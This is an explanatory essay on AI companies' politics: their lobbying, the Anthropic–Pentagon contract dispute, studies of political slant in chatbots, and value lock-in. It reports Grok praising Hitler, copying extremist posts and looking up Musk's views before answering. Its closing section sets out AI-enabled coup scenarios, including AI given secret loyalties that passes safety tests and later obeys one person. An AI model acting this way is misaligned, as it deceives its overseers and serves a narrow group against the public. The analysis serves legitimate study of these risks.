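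Employees are the strongest internal check when the job market makes them hard to replace, but they have influence only when many of them care about the same issue. Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018 after staff protested. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withheld a promised political donation after employees objected to an earlier one.

Investors can sell their shares or sue, but they usually can't outvote a founder whose shares carry extra votes. At Meta's annual meetings, outside investors have repeatedly proposed one vote per share, and Zuckerberg's votes have defeated the proposal each time.

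Customers and suppliers may have more influence than shareholders. SpaceX's filing showed that Anthropic was paying it $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Musk was the largest donor to the Republican side in the midterms, and Trump had called Anthropic a radical left company. The companies made the deal anyway, which suggests that commercial interest can outweigh even strong political differences. The contract also gives each company a reason not to provoke the other.

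Governments can do more than any of these groups, because they write the rules, award contracts and can punish companies. Courts can limit what governments do, but they act slowly.

### State and federal AI rules

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should be national and that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill.

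Party politics explains almost none of the disagreement over SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Six weeks after endorsing Trump, Elon Musk, his most prominent supporter among AI leaders, said the state should probably pass it. OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had donated to Biden, opposed it.

Commercial interest explains well enough why OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would have exposed them to costs and lawsuits. Musk's support for it fits his stated beliefs, since he had warned about the dangers of AI for about a decade. A less generous explanation is that xAI was far behind OpenAI and stood to gain from anything that slowed the leading companies, although the bill would have covered xAI too.

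The argument then moved to whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to protect AI companies from a patchwork of state laws, which it said would slow American developers in competing with China. Republicans in Congress then proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Critics replied that unless a national law replaced the state laws, the companies would face hardly any AI rules. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

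OpenAI's request suited Trump's policy, but the company had made a similar argument against SB 1047 while Biden was president, so it probably did not take its position from either administration.

Anthropic also supported SB 53, a milder California law of 2025 that makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of stoking fear to get rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. SB 53's strictest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, which counts against that charge. But Anthropic was already publishing safety plans, so it had less to change to comply with the law than a rival that wasn't.

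Belief in the dangers of AI is still the best single explanation of Anthropic's position, because the company supported rules that its main competitors opposed and the White House disliked. But this belief has less influence on the company when acting on it would threaten the business. Mowshowitz concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would not slow frontier development alone and wanted the whole industry to slow down together.

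### Opposing super PACs

The same disagreement shaped the industry's spending on the 2026 midterms. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who want light national AI rules instead of state ones. Meta set up its own committees, mainly for state elections.

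Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, lead the group. Each of the two networks created separate committees to back Democrats and Republicans.

They opposed each other most directly over Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent money to defeat him, while a committee allied with Public First Action supported him. Some ads against Bores attacked his earlier job at Palantir because of that company's work for the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, is a prominent conservative who co-founded Palantir. The network was evidently willing to use a left-wing argument against a candidate whose AI policy it disliked.

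Leading the Future's choices fit commercial interest much better than party loyalty. Its supporters say that inconsistent state rules would hold back innovation and help China, and many of them no doubt believe it, but they also own companies that the rules would affect. Anthropic may have donated because of its beliefs about safety or because it wanted rules it could meet more easily than its rivals could. The donation is harder to explain as an attempt to please the administration, which was on the other side.

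Brockman's donation was personal. OpenAI also lobbied for national rules, so the donation was consistent with the company's position, but it doesn't show what most people there wanted.

### Military work before the dispute

AI companies began accepting more military work before Trump returned to power. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024. Meta opened its models to American defence agencies the day before the November 2024 election. Two days after the election, Anthropic announced that Palantir and Amazon would supply Claude to those agencies, a deal that must have been in negotiation before the vote.

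In February 2025, two weeks after Trump's inauguration, Google removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Human rights groups said Google had replaced a clear limit with a vague commitment to responsible use. The timing is consistent with political pressure, but Google was the last of the four companies to change its policy, and its competitors were already winning national security business.

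In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The companies' leaders had quite different politics, so competition and government demand explain the agreements better than a shared turn to the right does.

### Anthropic's refusal

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over the terms of that work. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the emails, meetings and public statements on both sides.

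In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to give up two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its terms for military customers already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

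Amodei said that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he said that AI makes things possible that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing laws, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. The Pentagon answered that elected leaders and Congress, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out.

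Events then moved quickly:

1. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into all of its AI contracts.
2. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's abilities and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply essential goods, to make it provide Claude without the limits.
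3. On February 26 Amodei publicly refused.
4. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
5. On March 3 Hegseth formally made the designation. The next morning one of his deputies, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

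Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because a company can hardly be both too dangerous to use and so essential that it must be forced to supply its product.

Of the three possible explanations for Anthropic's decision, government pressure is the easiest to rule out, since the company did the opposite of what the government wanted. Commercial interest is also a poor explanation. The agreement was small for a company whose revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but Anthropic told the courts that the threatened designation could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A reputation for keeping its limits may have helped Anthropic attract customers and researchers, but that was an uncertain reward for a large and immediate risk.

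The remaining explanation is the leaders' convictions, though not necessarily their party politics. Anthropic had done classified work for both the Biden and Trump administrations, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one. He was defending a view about what AI should be used for, and had held the same two limits throughout the company's military work.

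Leaders with similar politics responded differently to the Pentagon's terms. Altman had opposed Trump in 2016 and donated to Biden, yet OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful" wording but said its contract and technical safeguards also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and AI-directed autonomous weapons. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater". Altman later conceded the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. Altman also said the government should not have designated Anthropic a risk.

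Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, both signed a pledge in 2018 not to help build lethal autonomous weapons. Supplying a general AI model for all lawful uses doesn't necessarily break that pledge, but the supplier gives up control over whether others use the model for such weapons. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

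### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued under two laws and got opposite results. On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. She pointed out that Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and that Hegseth had attacked its "Silicon Valley ideology". She also found the government's security argument weak. It had suggested that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but by the time of the ruling nobody disputed that the company had no way to reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

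Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she objected to the much wider penalties, such as the ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. The law she applied is about adversaries who might sabotage a system.

A month later, on September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority applied a broader 2018 law and decided that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the armed forces can't keep using an old version forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that they also worried an overly restricted model might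 stop working during an operation.

The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for campaigning for AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank close to Trump, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for commanders. The Pentagon's concern has some merit and is a reason to buy from another company, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury and NASA had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army should have to cancel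 its subscription.

The government seems to have acted against Anthropic because of the contract dispute. Hegseth had demanded the same wording from every AI supplier and would probably have left Anthropic alone if it had signed. But the language of the announcements and the breadth of the bans are hard to explain without hostility to the company's perceived politics.

Support for Anthropic crossed the usual political lines. The Clearinghouse's record of the case lists briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and four technology trade associations. Many of the industry's leaders had courted Trump, but its trade associations still shared an interest in limiting this kind of punishment.

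On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

### Living with the administration

Anthropic and the government kept working together while they fought in court. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and Amodei had what the company called productive talks at the White House. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. On September 29, four days after Anthropic lost its appeal, Amodei signed Trump's voluntary safety agreement alongside the companies that had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

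Anthropic gave up little by signing, which was consistent with its support for safety rules. Meta and OpenAI, whose leaders had already courted Trump, were continuing a policy of staying on good terms with whoever was in power.

Government pressure also affects companies that never have a public dispute. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. A chief executive who privately agreed with Amodei about autonomous weapons would now have a strong reason to accept those demands, as would one who had voted for Trump. Founders protected from other shareholders by dual-class shares can still lose the government's business.

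## Do AI models reflect their owners' politics?

A founder with voting control can order a change to a company's lobbying or military contracts, but changing what its AI model says about politics is harder because nobody writes the answers in advance. Models from companies whose leaders courted Trump have mostly continued to give more left-leaning than right-leaning answers. Elon Musk has tried hardest to change his company's model, Grok, and has only partly succeeded.

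### How political views get into a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, most of it from the internet. Each company chooses its own training text, but they all draw on much the same material. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* names Reddit, whose users lean left, and Wikipedia as major sources. Musk gave a similar explanation in a July 2025 post that Maginative quotes, complaining that the internet holds far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense because "The right doesn't write very much!"

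The company then pays people to rate the model's answers and trains it further to give more answers of the kind they prefer. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes early research in which models trained this way leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. A company can also train a model on written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why.

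The quickest way for a company to change a model's political answers is to edit its system instructions, which come before every conversation and which users normally don't see. This takes minutes and needs no new training. If an answer embarrasses the company, the company can add another instruction or retrain the model on better examples. Models that search the web also reflect the politics of the pages they find.

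When rival companies' models lean the same way politically, the most likely cause is something the companies share, such as training text. A new instruction is probably responsible if one model's answers change suddenly.

### How researchers measure slant

The simplest way to measure a model's politics is to give it a quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 questions and places people on separate economic and social scales. The Pew Research Center's quiz has 16 and sorts people into groups from left to right. Quizzes make it easy to compare models, but few people ask a chatbot to fill one in, and even the order of the options can affect the answers. Two quizzes can also give different results. When Brookings researchers tested Grok in autumn 2025, it had moved right on the Political Compass since 2024, yet Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

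Another method uses paired prompts, which ask a model to do the same task for opposite sides, such as writing one essay for stricter voter identification laws and one against them. Researchers then compare the essays' quality and count the refusals, without having to decide which side is right. But a model can help both sides equally well and still lean left when a user asks a question without taking a side.

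Researchers can also ask people from both parties whether an answer seems slanted. This measures what users notice, although they may see slant in an accurate answer they dislike.

Forced-choice questions show which way a model leans but not how far, so they can make a small slant look huge. A model that rates the Democrat at 51 out of 100 and the Republican at 49 in each of 100 races will pick the Democrat every time if it has to choose, just like a model that rates them at 90 and 10. When Brookings researchers used a Pew question to have chatbots rate each party out of 100, nearly every chatbot gave both parties 50 or didn't answer.

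### Countries, companies and creators

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, rather than asking for the models' opinions. Each model did this in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages it supported. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourable its description was, from very negative to very positive. The researchers labelled each figure with the causes that person supported or opposed, such as environmentalism or the free market, and averaged each model's ratings for each cause.

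The clearest differences were between regions and languages. Answers in English from American models were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Answers in Chinese from Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people with progressive causes, and an early version of Grok was the least favourable. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini. Musk's influence is a poor explanation for Grok's position, because Anthropic's models were similar and its founders had little in common with Musk politically in 2024.

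The title therefore fits countries better than individual owners. Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify causes, and using each model to judge its own descriptions could have mixed slant in the descriptions with slant in the judgments. The study tested models from 2024, although a journal didn't publish it until early 2026 (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

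### What users of both parties notice

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and even Democrats saw a slant in those of seven of the eight.

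OpenAI's models seemed the most left-leaning, with a slant about four times as large as Google's, and xAI's came second. Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that in a later run, in late summer 2025, users rated Grok the most left-leaning of all. By then, Musk's xAI had spent months changing Grok's instructions. Testing the underlying model without those instructions would have missed their effect, but it would have shown how little the rest of the model had changed.

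Users saw Google's models as the least slanted, although Buyl and colleagues had found Gemini the most progressive of the American models months earlier. Both results can be right, because a model can give balanced answers about the death penalty and still describe human rights campaigners more warmly than nationalists.

Users in both parties thought neutral answers were better than slanted ones, and instructing a model to be neutral reduced the slant they saw. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid taking sides, whatever their leaders believe. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta and to Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency business, on matters unrelated to this research.

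### Most models didn't follow their leaders

If leaders' gestures towards Trump had changed their products, models should have moved right in 2025. Brookings researchers tested this by asking newer versions of the chatbots the same questions, word for word, as a 2024 study. They found a noticeable shift right only in Grok. The other mainstream chatbots stayed left of centre when they answered, but Gemini consistently refused to answer and the newest Claude often refused, so the comparison provides little evidence about those two.

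The Washington Post ran a newer test in June 2026. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) used questions from Westwood and Hall's research but limited each answer to 30 words, then recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The percentages are from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

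| Model | Company and its political position | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, whose chief executive courted Trump after the 2024 election | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, a Chinese company | 70% |
| Arya | Gab, a right-wing social media site | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, which was suing the Trump administration | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | SpaceX, whose owner was a leading Republican donor | 40% |
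| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google, whose chief executive attended Trump's inauguration | 7% |

The models' political ranking bears little relation to the companies' politics. OpenAI's model leaned further left than Anthropic's, even though Anthropic was fighting the government. GPT's answers may be consistent with Sam Altman's own views, but they show that a company can seek a president's favor without making its model more conservative.

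Each model answered about 30 questions, so one answer changes its score by about 3 percentage points. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, and Claude and Grok were practically tied. They differed more in their other answers. All of Claude's presented both sides, while Grok gave more purely right-leaning answers than any other model.

The word limit probably exaggerated the slant, because 30 words leave little room for a second argument. Anthropic objected that people don't normally use Claude this way, and OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the results. However, Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit.

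### How Musk's company changed Grok in 2025

Grok is the best case for studying an owner's influence because Musk complains publicly about particular answers and his company, xAI, has published many of Grok's instructions. The table combines timelines from PolitiFact and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* with xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

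| Date in 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February | An employee edited them without approval, according to xAI | Grok avoided naming Musk as a spreader of misinformation |
| May | A staff member added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa | Grok repeatedly raised the subject; xAI removed the passage |
| July 4–6 | Treat opinions in the media as biased and don't avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Users noticed more conservative answers |
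| July 7 | An update brought back old instructions by mistake, according to xAI | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" |
| July 11 | Don't blindly trust the mainstream media | Grok said there were only two genders, three days after saying there might be infinitely many |

The May passage reflected one of Musk's preoccupations, but xAI called it an "unauthorized modification", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The company then published the instructions. Neither the May change nor the one in February establishes that Musk gave an order.

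The July 7 update to Grok is better evidence of poor control than of Musk's politics. It ran for 16 hours, and xAI blamed three instructions, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to match the tone of users' posts, and to reply like a human. When users posted extremist material, Grok copied it. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the first was missing from the instructions xAI had published, so outsiders couldn't rely on them to see what Grok's developers had told it.

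Musk's influence is clearest in a case that Brookings researchers describe. In July 2025 a user asked Grok for the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and its answer was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day a new version's answer was low birth rates, which Musk often talks about.

The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the instructions xAI had used at different times. By July 11, changes to the instructions had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Many of the social answers therefore moved against the wishes of Musk, who had complained for months that Grok was too "woke".

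The reporters also tested a business version of Grok that ran without the public version's instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This comparison is close to a controlled experiment, and it suggests that much of the slant in Grok's answers on X came from a few sentences of instructions rather than from its training.

### Searching for the owner's opinion

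Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. When AFP asked about New York's mayoral election, the answer included a note that a candidate's plan for a $30 minimum wage might conflict with "Elon's vision". In most of AFP's tests, though, Grok's answers didn't mention Musk.

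xAI said nobody had intended this. By its account, which Willison quotes, Grok's reasoning went from having no opinion of its own to being a product of xAI, and then to finding out what the company or Musk had said. The computer scientist Talia Ringer gave a similar explanation to Fast Company Middle East: Grok might be treating "Who do you support?" as a question about xAI's leaders.

If that is right, a model can copy its owner's politics without being told to, just because the owner is famous and has posted a lot. xAI told Grok to rely on independent analysis instead. The Decoder (2025) reported that the company also wrote in the instructions that it did not want Grok to follow Musk's statements and that it was working on a fix to the model itself.

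### Grok's politics in 2026

Newer research gives more evidence that Grok has a distinctive slant. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, using 77 kinds of task, including opinion articles and social media posts. Five of the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender.

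*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gives the scores, where positive numbers mean support and 2 is the maximum. Grok scored 1.55 on deporting people with dual citizenship, while the other five models averaged 0.68. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the others averaged 0.83. On average, the other models also leaned towards allowing deportation, but less strongly than Grok.

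Grok also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia launched in late 2025 as a supposedly less biased alternative to Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four AI models compare 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral. It was more favourable to politicians on the economic right and harsher on social liberals, while Wikipedia favoured social liberals.

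*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. This was true for only about half of Democrats, because Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians' biographies further left. In a more direct test of Musk's interests, the biographies of Republicans in races where his super PAC had spent money showed no extra bias. Musk may have affected Grokipedia's general outlook, but there is no sign here that anyone adjusted it to help the candidates he was paying to elect.

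### Who should I vote for?

In the weeks before the 2026 midterms, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races. Convovo instructed the models to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides", according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). When the models chose a major-party candidate, GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time.

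Those percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the full counts for each model's 1,437 responses, three per race. GPT refused 313 times and chose the Democrat 1,082 times, or in 75% of all its responses. Grok refused 375 times and chose the Republican 952 times, or in 66%.

Grok's choices seem to have depended heavily on web searches. Its search results included X in 41% of answers and a conservative Christian voter guide in 39%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access. When Convovo turned off search and also listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43.

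The researchers also saw instructions they hadn't written in some of the Grok requests. They used the interface for software developers, so the results don't show what ordinary users saw. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. Grok's answers matched Musk's campaign spending, but the test can't separate his influence from that of the search results.

### The "woke AI" order and the companies' own tests

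In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It required agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings points out that the order's definition of ideological bias includes ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. The right objects to most of these ideas, so a company could reasonably read the order as a request to move its models right rather than to the centre.

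The order applies only to AI models the government buys. A supplier could comply by giving government customers a version with special instructions, without changing the public one. The Washington Post's results from almost a year later give little sign that the order had changed the public versions.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests that autumn. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, some neutral and some politically charged, and scored the answers for five kinds of bias, including presenting political opinions as the model's own and covering only one side. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed any political bias.

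Anthropic used 1,350 paired prompts to measure how often a model treated both sides equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) but ahead of GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%). The test is more credible because Anthropic published it even though two rivals scored higher. The results also count against the idea that a model matches its owner's politics, since Musk's model scored near the top for even-handedness and Mark Zuckerberg's scored lowest, after Zuckerberg had spent most of a year courting Trump.

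These scores are compatible with the Post's findings, because a model that can write a good essay for either side may still not volunteer both sides in a 30-word answer. Hall's main objection is that both companies used AI models, including their own, to judge bias, and that such ratings often differ from what Americans perceive. The conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2025) complained that OpenAI defined bias too narrowly. One of the group's examples was another forced choice, a request for a one-word answer about which party was more responsible for a government shutdown.

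### How precisely can an owner set a model's politics?

An owner can change a particular answer within a day, but giving a model a consistent political outlook is much harder. The best evidence on why comes from research on values other than party politics. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test results, but it didn't improve results in separate audits. Training a model on the right answers may therefore change little beyond those answers.

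Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If Anthropic has this problem with values it has worked on for years, an owner with a list of political complaints will probably have it too.

Gab built its Arya model to be conservative. Arya gave conservative answers to nearly all of Brookings' quiz questions, although it changed its answer between attempts on 42.5% of them. In the Post's test, half of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, or its training may have affected quiz answers more than ordinary writing.

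Gemini's example suggests that a company can control a model's general style better than its ideology. A single rule to present both sides works for almost any political question, while a party line needs a different position on each issue.

Musk has moved Grok to the right on several subjects, and the Swedish and Grokipedia results suggest that the change now goes beyond a few instructions on X. But Grok's answers don't reliably match his views. In the Post's test, it gave only left-leaning arguments on 40% of questions, but took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, one of the subjects he cares about most. A change on one subject barely moves an average over 30 or 60 questions, so an owner could influence the answers that matter most to him while the model still looked moderate overall.

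## Could leaders' values have a lasting effect through AI?

A company can undo a chatbot's political slant in its next version. Some philosophers and AI researchers worry about a more lasting effect, in which the people who control the most capable AI fix their own values in place for centuries or longer. For technology leaders to do this, four things would have to happen:

1. A few leaders control decisive AI systems, meaning systems that give them an advantage nobody else can offset.
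2. Their values differ from those of the public, or of the other elites who might have been in charge instead.
3. Those values enter the AI systems, or institutions that rely on them.
4. The result resists later change.

The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the steps combine. Nobody has the evidence to estimate the real probabilities well.

| Step | Invented chance, if the earlier steps happen | Overall chance if this step were certain |
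|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.8 | 4% |
| Different values | 0.5 | 6.4% |
| Entry into systems | 0.4 | 8% |
| Resistance to change | 0.2 | 16% |

Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.032, or about 3%. The overall chance can't exceed that of the least likely step, so someone certain of the first three would still get only 20%, the chance of the fourth. Most evidence about technology leaders' politics concerns the second step, but the conclusion depends most on the fourth.

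The argument also does not show that the outcome would be bad. A leader's values could be better than the public's, and some things, such as basic human rights, may be worth making permanent.

### What value lock-in means

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may cool and set. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, calls the claims behind this image contentious: that society is fairly malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that rigidity tends to follow.

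MacAskill calls the setting of values "value lock-in". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines it as having happened when powerful people and institutions might once have ended up with many different values, but only a much smaller range is now likely. An earlier definition by Riedel, summarised in *What is lock-in*, required a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. The 2023 definition doesn't, so several rival powers could lock in values between them.

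Something can be locked in even if it could still be changed. For example, a law is locked in for practical purposes if a dictator could repeal it any day but never will.

Past rulers failed to achieve this because they died, lost wars or depended on soldiers and officials who could turn against them. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, could remove most of these limits. A dominant government or company might proceed as follows:

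1. Train an AGI to understand its goals in detail, including how to apply them to unfamiliar cases.
2. Store copies in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all.
3. Have AI systems do the work for which regimes now need people, including policing and fighting.
4. Regularly restart an original copy to check whether the working systems still follow the original goals.

Storing the goals is the easy part, because keeping several copies makes errors rare. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage, a majority vote among three copies gives the wrong answer about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five does so about 0.001% of the time.

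Keeping an AGI's goals from drifting as it learns is harder. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AGI's are too, new experiences could change them. Finnveden and colleagues can't rule out every source of drift, but they still think a society could more likely than not stay stable for a trillion years, unless aliens intervene. They argue only that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it.

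In a later essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill points out that rulers wouldn't need all the technology at the start. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If it had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or more than 10,000 years. If the periods stayed at 10 years each, its chance of lasting that long would be practically zero. The argument therefore depends on whether rulers could keep the risk per period constant as the periods doubled in length.

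In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that long-lived things have stable values. Firms, cities and nations outlive people, yet their values change, and old software tends to stop working properly. He also thinks MacAskill hasn't shown how one power would come to dominate the world.

Even Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, chose lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*.

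Milder forms of entrenchment are common and don't need AI. For example, California has a new constitutional ban on wealth taxes, but voters can still repeal the ban, so it is far from lock-in.

### Seizing power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a small group might gain enough power to attempt lock-in. Today, anyone who wants to seize a country needs many people to help, or at least to stand aside. The authors think advanced AI could weaken this protection in several ways:

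- Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every safety test and later follow that person's orders.
- A few insiders could keep the best AI for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to themselves.

This route requires an AI system to obey someone, but not to share their political views, so Musk's difficulty in making Grok reliably conservative is little reassurance. Voting control also matters less here, because a chief executive whom the board could fire might still plant a secret loyalty in the system if few colleagues could check its training.

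The 3% in the earlier example could also come entirely from the risk of a coup. Suppose leaders' ordinary influence on AI never lasts, and step 3 can happen only through a coup. If the chance of that were 10%, and the new ruler then had an 80% chance of keeping power for good, the total would be the same (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.032). Preventing coups would then eliminate the danger, but making chatbots politically balanced would not reduce it.

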